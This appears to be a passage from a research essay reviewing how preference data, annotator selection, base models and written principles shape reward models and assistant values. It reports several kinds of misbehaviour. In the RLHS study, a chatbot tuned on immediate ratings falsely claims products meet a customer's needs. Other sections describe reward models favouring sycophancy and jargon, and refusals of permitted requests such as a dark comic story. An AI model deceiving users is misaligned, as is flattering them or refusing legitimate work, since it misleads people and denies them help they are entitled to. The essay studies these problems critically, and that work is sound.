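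3. Show a language model five pairs in which an ingredient is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. The answer is a short description such as "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard it if the results do not match.
4. Test whether the feature predicts the annotators' choices, using a regression:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + βz + γd)

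Here z is the amount of the feature in A minus the amount in B, d is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. A positive β means annotators tended to choose the response with more of the feature, after allowing for length. The first three steps find the measurable preferences and need no human judgements, so designers could run them before paying any annotators.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Anthropic collected one of them, HH-RLHF, to train helpful and harmless assistants. Another contains votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two assistants, and a third contains upvotes from Reddit. PRISM and Community Alignment both aim to cover a wide range of values. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF and a mixture used for the Tulu 3 models.

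The features predicted choices fairly well. On average, their improvement over guessing was 67% as large as that of a purpose-trained reward model and 84% as large as that of the full embeddings. Compared with the reward model, the figure was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A short list of phrases therefore accounts for most of what a reward model can learn from LMArena's votes, but less than a third of what it can learn from HH-RLHF.

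The table lists some of the expressed preferences. Each figure is the change in a response's chance of being chosen, in percentage points, after adjusting for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
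| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Promotes traditional, cautious choices | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values, but the two datasets can reveal quite different things. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, in tone and in whether the model engages at all. When asked about abortion, for example, one model gives substantive information and another declines. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted for diverse values, and they differ in content, such as whether they stress tradition, the environment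 or saving money. Someone who cared a great deal about tradition could easily have shown it in Community Alignment but would have had far fewer chances in PRISM. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports that training methods struggle to learn varied preferences from existing datasets because the candidate responses are too alike.

Choosing a source of responses therefore resembles deleting a column, but a deleted column can influence a model only through a correlated feature. When candour never varies within a pair, a reward model can still give it a large weight, though the annotators had no say in that weight.

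### Opposite lessons about refusal

Annotators in HH-RLHF tended to reject responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of being chosen more than any other feature the method found. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that visitors had overwhelmingly chosen a response with unsafe content over one that refused to produce it.

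Developers often mix several datasets to train one assistant. If they mix these two, the reward model receives contradictory evidence about refusals, and the outcome depends partly on how many rows come from each. The developers' choice of proportions therefore influences how readily the assistant refuses, even if they never discuss refusals.

Movva and colleagues also tested how much the LMArena votes matter. They trained a reward model on the votes and gave it the safety questions from RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing would score 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it systematically favoured the wrong responses. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, it scored 46.2%, and its results on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, hardly changed.

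That experiment shows that the labels affected the reward model. It does not show why visitors voted as they did, because the regressions only find correlations. The figure for sustainability in Community Alignment, for example, probably reflects annotators rejecting irrelevant answers rather than hostility to environmentalism. Most of the annotators (75%) described themselves as politically in the centre or on the left. In one pair, the user wanted ideas for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the rejected response said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or buying second-hand.

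A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability, and mark down a good answer to someone who asks how to cut a household's emissions. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the annotators' choices. In much the same way, the weight on age absorbed the effect of drinking when the drinking column was missing. The full text makes it possible to separate relevance from sustainability, but the model also needs pairs in which the answer that mentions sustainability is at least as relevant as the other.

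### What the base model brings

A reward model starts out as a language model, and preference data then adjust it. If the data don't determine a weight, the original language model may. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for the original model's influence in ten leading reward models that anyone can download. Six began as versions of Meta's Llama and four as versions of Google's Gemma.

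In the test, each reward model scored a long list of single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The question had 54 versions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To measure values from these scores, the researchers used dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One dictionary separates words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success"), from words about communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). The researchers compared how highly each reward model ranked the two groups.

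The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

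These ten models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained new ones from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then persisted. In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, it took about 100,000 to mitigate the gap. Even with that many, a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both of the others, favouring communion more than Gemma did.

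A striking gap also remained between two reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method was designed to preserve abilities of the original language model and may have preserved its leanings too, which weakens this evidence. The evidence about where the gap comes from is firmer, because the researchers found the same split in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assigned to these words before any tuning.

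One-word answers differ greatly from the advice an assistant gives, though, and a model that scores "freedom" above "love" might give the same advice as one that doesn't. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to the example of the friend's bad novel. Someone has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The language model picks a reply from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". From many replies, the researchers estimated how much weight a model gave to being informative, to being kind, and to how the speaker comes across.

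They tuned models in all eight combinations of two base models, two preference datasets and two training algorithms. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model seemed to have a more lasting effect than the dataset or the algorithm. With only two of each, this is suggestive at best. The base models had also already been instruction-tuned, so some of their effect could come from data that earlier developers chose. Still, the finding fits the results for agency and communion, and it concerns a trade-off that divides people morally. A designer who collects comparisons about candour and tact may be adjusting a balance that somebody else's training had largely set.

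### Small imbalances, strong habits

Reward models can also exaggerate patterns in their data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They had a language model rewrite ordinary responses to increase one feature while changing as little else as possible. A second rewrite removed the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. For each feature, they compared the reward models' choices on 100 pairs with the majority verdict of three people on each pair.

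The reward models scored the exaggerated version higher more than 60% of the time. Choices by reward models and language-model judges conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people liked too. On average across the five features, people slightly disliked having more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model favored it (+0.36).

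The training data may partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The imbalance for jargon is slight, and the chosen responses may well have been better in other ways. Training that rewards accurate prediction can still make use of it, because jargon predicts the annotators' choices slightly better than chance.

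The people who judged the rewritten pairs had not annotated the training data, so some of the disagreement might come from differences between the two groups. That seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the rewrites isolated features that usually appear with others.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding comparisons in which the rejected response had more of the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For sycophancy, however, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already favoured flattering responses less often than people did, and the new data widened the gap. The researchers call this an overcorrection. Someone who thinks an assistant ought to flatter people less than they would like might call it an improvement. Which description fits depends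 on whether human approval is the right standard, a question also at issue in the dispute about candour and tact.

It is also hard to treat what a reward model learns as a statement of the annotators' values. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants had said they cared about with their ratings of 29,347 responses. People who said they cared about an attribute tended to prefer the models that other people saw as having more of it. But when the researchers measured signs of the attribute in the text itself, these people did not favour the responses with more of those signs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that typical annotators in PRISM and in a dataset about harm were routinely inconsistent across similar prompts. A reward model trained on these ratings could reward concrete features that neither the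 designers nor the annotators would list among their priorities.

### Two audits of "values"

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, asked whether a reward model learns the values its designers intended. They studied two versions of a reward model, one trained with HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 pairs, and one trained without it. A language model labelled each response for 19 features. The researchers called two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, "target" features and the other 17 "spoilers", meaning things a model might learn by accident. They then estimated how many points each feature added to a response's score.

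Training on HH-RLHF did have the intended effect on harmlessness. Before training, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things being equal. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence, a spoiler, still raised the score by 0.81 points, down from 1.40.

After training, the reward model still scored the response that annotators had rejected higher than the one they chose in 26% of pairs. The language model that labelled the features agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. Revel and colleagues think that ambiguous pairs explain part of this disagreement, since the labelling model found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the responses in 73% of all pairs.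 The reward model may represent the designers' aims better than the data do if the annotators made mistakes, but if they meant what they chose, its scores go against their actual preferences. The audit doesn't show which is the case, and the researchers warn that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

The distinction between targets and spoilers also depends on a judgement. Respect for privacy counts as a spoiler because it is not one of the two named goals, but few people would mind a reward model learning to penalise breaches of privacy.

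*Value Imprint*, an audit by Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), examined the broader range of human values in preference datasets. The team derived seven categories from articles in philosophy and related journals, sorted 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by hand, and trained a classifier to sort the rest and two other datasets. Of the hand-sorted examples, 37% were about information seeking, 31% about wisdom or knowledge, and only 3% about justice and rights. In WebGPT Comparisons, OpenAI's dataset of answers to questions, the classifier assigned 0.04% of examples to justice and rights.

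The figures do not support the conclusion that these datasets teach assistants to value knowledge above justice. In HH-RLHF, wisdom or knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the chosen responses and 33.71% of the rejected ones, while justice and rights accounted for 1.76% of both. If annotators had been rewarding one value over another, the chosen and rejected shares should differ. For the other two datasets, Obi and colleagues classified only one response to each prompt, so their figures could not show what annotators preferred.

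The audit mostly measures what people talked about, not what they approved of. A question about which military branch has the most personnel counts as wisdom, and a question about buying a slave counts as justice. The audit is still useful because a dataset with few conversations about rights gives a reward model little evidence about them, so the base model's leanings may have more influence.

### What the text leaves out

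Even a model that reads text perfectly can use only what the text contains. Raw text helps the frightened parent only if the parent mentions the swallowed tablets. If the parent and someone with bad intentions both type just "how much is dangerous for a two-year-old?", their two rows have the same prompt.

The best answer can depend on who is asking and why. Each item in *PairPref* (2026), a test for assistants that remember their users, pairs two cases that differ only in the situation. The user's standing preference, the request and the four candidate replies stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one case. For example, someone who usually wants blunt criticism might not want it for a eulogy due in an hour. Anyone using a dataset that records the request without the situation would have to treat both cases alike, or treat the difference as noise.

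Annotators also usually judge a response before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rating responses after the outcome is known. The researchers tuned one chatbot on ratings given straight after each conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model supplied both sets of ratings. In the final test, real people shopped with help from a chatbot that could see product features they could not.

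| Chatbot tuned on | Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Shoppers liked the two chatbots about equally before learning the outcome. In one simulated conversation, the chatbot tuned on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. No analysis of the conversation alone could reveal that the claim was false, because the text didn't include the televisions' actual resolution.

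The text also leaves out the views of people outside the conversation. An annotator judging advice on how to dismiss an employee reads the manager's question and the assistant's recommendation, but nothing from the employee. Many annotators will imagine the employee's side, but their verdicts then depend on what they happen to imagine.

Designers can defend these omissions on practical grounds, since outcomes take time to learn and recording users' circumstances would invade their privacy. But if they say that the response with more immediate approval is the better one, they commit themselves to the view that later consequences make no difference or that annotators foresee them well enough. A consequentialist would have to reject the first view, and the shopping experiment counts against the second. Designers can avoid both views by claiming only that immediate approval is imperfect but the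 best evidence available.

### Commitments and side effects

The emphasis on harmlessness in HH-RLHF is a commitment by the test of justification, because designers who make harmlessness a goal need to believe that an assistant ought to avoid harm. Community Alignment asked a model for responses with diverse values, which also requires some view about which disagreements an assistant should take into account. Both positions are compatible with many moral theories, so they support the weak claim more than the strong one.

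The preference for jargon is different, because no developer had to believe that jargon is good to justify collecting the data, and most would be embarrassed to find that preference there. The same is true of the gap between Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is as much a matter of values as of performance. That is true of the choice's effects, but a developer who picked Llama because it was cheap to run did not need to rank freedom above love. Both effects are unintended, and by themselves they support neither claim.

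An audit changes this, because a developer who knows about an effect and leaves it in place has made a choice that others can question. Whether the effect began as an accident still matters for blame, but much less for what the developer now has to justify. Suppose a company wants to train on LMArena's votes and has read about the refusals. If it uses the votes as they are, it needs a reason why an assistant should follow visitors who chose unsafe content. If it reverses the labels, it needs a reason to overrule those visitors, and if it drops the pairs, it needs a reason to ignore their votes.

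Reversing the labels is probably uncontroversial for many of these pairs, but not for all. One of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest concerns a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it, the other refused because the story implied harmful acts, and visitors chose the story. Marking the refusal as better means holding that an assistant should refuse to write this dark humour, which many people who care about artistic freedom would reject. Someone who accepts the label because it makes the assistant safer is putting caution ahead of free expression, at least in this case. Reversing the label to repair the data therefore introduces the kind of specific, contested position that the strong claim requires.

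Other findings leave developers with less to defend. A developer who learns that her base model leans towards agency may not know what the right balance would be, and may have no neutral base model to switch to. She can reasonably say that one-word answers are poor evidence about the advice an assistant gives, and that she will watch for differences that matter. This defence will weaken if later studies find such differences in what assistants tell people.

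Audits also miss a great deal. The features that Movva and colleagues could describe accounted for less than a third of what a reward model learned from HH-RLHF. Designers cannot have committed themselves to any ranking of values hidden in the rest, because nobody can yet say what it is. But we can still ask them why they think it is acceptable to release an assistant without knowing.

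## What is decided by choosing and instructing annotators?

Before anyone can audit a preference dataset, its designers have to recruit annotators and tell them what to judge. Suppose the designers want a candid assistant, but an annotator chooses the tactful response to the question about the friend's bad novel. Whether she has made a mistake depends on what the designers need her for, and Coyne distinguishes three possible roles.

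### Three roles for an annotator

Suppose an annotator prefers a tactful answer where the designers would prefer a candid one. If she is applying the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to judge themselves, her choice is an error and they can correct it. If she is providing evidence, either about some fact or about what the community thinks, her choice gives them a reason to reconsider, since she may know something about tact, or about what people want, that they don't. If she has authority, they ought to follow her choice even if they still think candour is better, much as a party that loses an election ought to accept the result.

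Coyne doubts that a single crowdworker has authority over anyone. A group could gain authority if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed to follow their decisions.

The role affects nearly everything that designers decide about annotators:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
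| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Gold labels, or agreement between annotators | As noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators | Usually as noise |
| Evidence about the community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of these | As information to keep |
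| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of these | By a fair rule, which needs its own moral defence |

Coyne argues that screening annotators with gold labels, the designers' own answers to some of the questions, is suitable only when the annotators' job is to extend the designers' judgement. When annotators are meant to provide independent evidence, their answers are most useful where they differ from what the designers already believe. If the designers drop everyone who disagrees with them, they learn only that the remaining annotators agree. Screening annotators who are meant to represent other people would be worse, like a government expelling legislators who vote against it.

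The one exception seems to be questions with a settled answer. If designers ask about the maximum daily dose of a painkiller and copy the gold answer from a pharmacology reference, they are testing annotators' knowledge rather than their agreement with the designers. They can't do this for questions such as whether candour is better than tact, where there is no answer to look up.

Each role also needs its own moral premise. Designers who use annotators to extend their own judgement have to defend that judgement, including every gold label. If they mark the candid response about the novel as correct, people who put tact first in that case cannot accept the label. Designers who give annotators authority need a political premise about who may decide for others. Both sides of the dispute about candour could accept such a premise. The strong claim is therefore most plausible where designers screen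 annotators for agreement with themselves.

Designers cannot coherently use that screening and also treat annotators as representatives whose judgments carry authority, because the screening removes the independence that gives representatives their authority. They can more easily treat the judgments as both evidence and authoritative. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict, for example, partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because the jurors were chosen at random.

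Coyne mainly proposes splitting annotation by dimension, with different annotators, instructions and checks for each. A company could use annotators to extend its own taste in tone, since the style of its product is largely its own business. It would ask knowledgeable people whether a medication dose is correct, and consult community standards on whether repeating offensive words from popular songs is itself offensive. A representative group would have the authority to decide whether the assistant should say who won the 2020 US election. The question of who won has a true answer, but Coyne thinks refusing to give it raises an issue of democratic legitimacy.

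This would make each part of a dataset easier to justify, but somebody has to sort the questions, and Coyne admits that the sorting is in effect metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are about. A designer who thinks "offensive" just means what the community finds offensive would survey the community. One who thinks a whole community can be wrong about what is offensive would look for people with better insight. The designers would still have to weigh tone, accuracy and offensiveness against one another, since the assistant gives only one response.

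### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose annotators

OpenAI's early projects mostly used annotators to extend the researchers' judgement. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers sent instructions and about 100 comparisons of their own to Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. The researchers acknowledged that many of their questions had no unambiguous right answer.

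*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a later OpenAI paper, reports that annotators agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But the researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. In hard cases, then, the researchers often had no agreed judgement for annotators to follow until they talked. The discussion may have either uncovered a view they already shared or created one.

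For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, looking for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. The researchers gave candidates a screening test, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers' own answers. They also scored candidates' replies to sensitive prompts, and later answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. As Coyne notes, the researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But they also asked candidates to name the groups whose sensitive speech they could recognise, which makes sense only if annotators know something the researchers do not.

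The screening may have changed the data less than one would expect. OpenAI hired a second group from the same companies without screening them. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened annotators, and they too strongly preferred the tuned models to the original GPT-3. OpenAI also split the screened annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators in their training data and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out.

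The researchers instructed annotators producing training data to put helpfulness first when a user asked for something potentially harmful. In the final evaluations, annotators were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said they really cared about. The training data therefore reflected a ranking that its designers did not endorse. They could defend it as a way to postpone some difficult design decisions, but a company that released an assistant with this ranking would need a better reason.

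*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that workers on Mechanical Turk produced about 80% of the data for Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The researchers invited workers in the United States who had the site's "master" qualification, and selected among them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, not for agreement about which responses were helpful or harmless. They conjectured that people who wrote well would also judge well, so Coyne classes the annotators as a source of evidence. The conjecture may be right, but this method of selection also favours people who are articulate in English, whose views may differ from other people's.

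Anthropic mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but it did tell them that "lying isn't helpful". If a user asks what the assistant thinks of their bad novel, an annotator who believes false praise would help the user has to set that belief aside. To justify the instruction, the designers must assume that an assistant should not comfort people with lies, which some thoughtful people reject. This assumption is still narrower than a moral theory. Someone who tells white lies to friends could accept the instruction on the grounds that an assistant that lies to some users would lose the trust of all of them.

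### What developers disclose now

Outsiders can examine these choices only because the researchers published them, and developers have since disclosed less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documentation of six families of models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, for answers to ten questions about their objectives and data. All the developers aimed at helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely explained which of these takes priority when they conflict, and often left unclear who had chosen them. They usually described the form of the annotators' judgements but said little about how they selected and trained the annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites Chalkidis as finding that major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

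A California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. Under its text, in the online collection ETO AGORA, they must describe the types of labels in any labelled dataset. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm alert, lists the twelve kinds of information that the law covers, and none concerns who supplied the labels or what instructions those people received. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries that mention data from human evaluators as a general category, without naming any dataset. Another developer, xAI, sued California, arguing that the law forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

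A developer can therefore comply with the law without revealing which of Coyne's roles its annotators had. This matters because a company that screens annotators for agreement with its staff, then presents its assistant's behaviour as the public's choice, shifts some of the blame for bad answers onto people who had little say in them.

### What the question assumes

Designers also decide how annotators can answer. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that most of those collecting comparisons didn't let annotators say that neither response was good. An annotator who thinks both responses are dangerous must still choose one. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so it treats this choice the same as one between two excellent responses.

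How much a missing option matters depends on the question. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) let people say that two courses of action were about equally good, but people did so only 7% of the time. When Bigman and Gray offered an equal-treatment option for self-driving cars, however, almost everyone chose it. Designers who leave out an option cannot tell from the finished dataset whether many people would have chosen it.

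Some designers ask annotators for more than a choice between two responses. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, and ranking nine gives 36 comparisons. In evaluations they also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes such as "gives harmful advice" and "expresses moral judgment". At first they also marked whether a response was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Coyne adds that helpfulness combines several qualities, including correctness, coherence and length. Two annotators rating helpfulness can therefore be judging different qualities.

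A deeper problem with a single overall score is that some values may have no common measure, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, a slightly higher income in one country would settle the choice, and for many people it would not. A score that ranks every pair of responses as better, worse or equal cannot represent this judgment.

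Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences leave out the content of values. A preference records only that one option is better, whereas concepts such as honesty and helpfulness help explain why. Suppose two annotators choose the candid response about the novel, one because it is honest and the other because it is short. They produce identical rows of data, but would disagree about a response that is honest and long. Without their reasons, there is not enough information to determine which way a reward model should generalise.

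One proposal is to model a decision in three stages: judge each option separately by each value, weigh the values against each other where possible, and then choose. Under this proposal, an assistant should follow standards that suit its role and are negotiated among the people affected, instead of anyone's preferences alone. This would replace one moral question with another, since people also disagree about whether a good assistant is candid or tactful, but it would at least make the disagreement explicit.

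There are good reasons to ask annotators for simple comparisons. Anthropic's researchers expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". For example, most people can tell which of two condolence letters is kinder, though few could define kindness. Designers also don't have to list the relevant values in advance, and annotators with different moral theories can all make the comparison. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves grant that a compact score is useful in practice, because a long list of comparisons gives little guidance in new cases.

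Designers can use such a score without believing that all values can be measured on a single scale, just as they can use the Bradley-Terry formula without a theory of value. They commit themselves to that view only if they claim that the highest-scoring response is always the best one.

### Does it matter who the annotators are?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a study presented in 2026, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on five dimensions, which gave 27,375 ratings. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and 20.9% less stereotyped. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. (The figures come from a regression on ordered categories,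 so they presumably describe odds and not points on the rating scale.)

However, only seven of the twenty combinations of five dimensions with gender, age, politics and ethnicity showed a significant effect. People also disagreed a great deal within each group. On toxicity, agreement was only 0.38 among both women and men, on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa.

The differences carried over to models. Ali and colleagues found that models tuned on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models tuned on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. The rating format had an effect of similar size. Tuning on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the same ratings were reduced to agree or disagree. Part of that gap could come from discarding the neutral ratings. Designers who worry about the mix of men and women among their annotators therefore have about as much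 reason to pay attention to the rating format.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found much less difference between groups. Their 550 annotators read everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to the team, and chose between two actions, one of which showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%, and the figure was 42% in both England and the United States. The widest gap between age groups was also on empathy, with 47% for people aged 18 to 34 and 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

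| | Ali and colleagues | Taubenfeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Responses about gender from a model without safety filtering | Everyday requests for advice |
| Task | Rate one response on five scales | Choose the better of two actions |
| Measure | Differences in ratings, allowing for other characteristics | Average choices over many dilemmas |
| Characteristics | Gender, age, politics, ethnicity, country | Gender, age, nationality |

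The studies conflict less than they seem to. Ali and colleagues found gender differences on toxicity and stereotyping, where the prompts concerned gender and many responses were probably offensive. They found none on emotional awareness, the dimension closest to empathy, and this fits Taubenfeld and colleagues' results. Ali and colleagues also found effects of politics and ethnicity, but Taubenfeld and colleagues' figures do not divide people by either.

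Two groups of annotators can also have similar averages while disagreeing about most cases. For example, if women chose the empathetic action in 80% of dilemmas about work and 20% of dilemmas about family, and men did the reverse, both groups would average 50% across equal numbers of work and family dilemmas. Similar averages therefore do not show that designers could replace one group with another and get the same dataset.

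The evidence suggests that annotators' identity matters for some questions and hardly at all for others. A designer who recruits only men to judge insults to women needs a moral defence for that choice, however large the pool, but probably does not need one for recruiting only men to compare poems about goldfish.

### Graders that follow written principles

The main alternative to human annotators is a language model that judges responses by written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the designers write the principles, and a model picks which of two responses follows them better. The designers then train a reward model on these choices instead of human ones. Chalkidis finds that developers increasingly rely on data from models, which are also much cheaper than human annotators.

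Written principles make some commitments easier to see. Coyne observes that annotators learn almost nothing about what the designers think from a heading such as "avoid harm", whereas a detailed principle records part of the designers' moral view. But the model still has to apply the principle, using what it learned from its training text about how people use the words. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public choose the principles, so the model extends their judgement rather than the designers'.

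Instructions can also assign graders different roles. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the prompts for several model graders. One prompt addresses the model as an expert on harmful responses and tells it to use its "overall judgement", considering whether a response is offensive, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without care. Another tells the model to predict which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote. The first prompt presents harm as something an expert can detect, while the second is a way to gather evidence of a community's preferences.

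Replacing human annotators with a model may also remove disagreement. When Taubenfeld and colleagues' annotators split evenly on a dilemma, a typical language model recommended the same action more than 90% of the time. Models from different companies agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. These models were giving advice and had been told to commit to one action, and they might be less uniform as graders. If they are just as uniform, a dataset graded by a model would favor the same answer almost every time on questions that divide people evenly.

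### When principles conflict

Principles do not decide every case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares annotators to judges, who have discretion where the law is unclear or conflicting. If a user mentions a headache, the principle "be helpful" may favour the response "Take an aspirin", while "refer to experts" favours "See a doctor". Whoever chooses between these responses also ranks the two principles, at least in this case.

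To measure this discretion, they took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI and two datasets about safety, the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of responses, the model GPT-4o judged which one each principle favoured, if either. There are three possible results:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one response and some favour the other.
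- **Indifference:** no principle favours either.

The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. They also did not settle the cases of indifference, where no principle on the list could explain an annotator's choice.

Where the principles agreed on a response, annotators still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. HH-RLHF's annotators never received the 21 principles, and they may have had good reasons that the list omits. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some principles. When GPT-4o acted as the annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as one would expect, since the consensus was based on its own judgments.

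When principles conflict, annotators' choices show which ones they put first. Suppose "reject cruelty" and "be helpful" conflict in 100 pairs, and annotators side with "reject cruelty" in 75 of them. Its supremacy over "be helpful" is then 75%. Buyl and colleagues combine these results into one priority score per principle, using the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of responses. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty scored highest. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech scored near the bottom, and no principle prevailed in every conflict.

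Free speech scores low in a part of HH-RLHF that comes from attempts to provoke harmful responses. Buyl and colleagues object that free speech is a fundamental right and should not rank below practical guidelines such as being helpful. In these conversations, however, protecting speech would often mean preferring a response that contains an insult, and an assistant that declines to write an insult does not stop the user from writing one. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the annotators would rank free speech so low elsewhere.

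The researchers then compared how annotators and models ranked the principles by measuring the share of pairs that the two put in opposite orders. The share was 14% to 21% for reward models that the researchers had trained on HH-RLHF. For models they had not trained on those data, it was about 35% for GPT-4o, 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53% for DeepSeek-V3. Tuning a small Llama model with one of the reward models did not bring it closer to the annotators: the share was 69% before and 71% after. These models are now old, and current ones may rank the principles differently. Still, the results show that the ranking of principles in a written list can depend on which model applies it.

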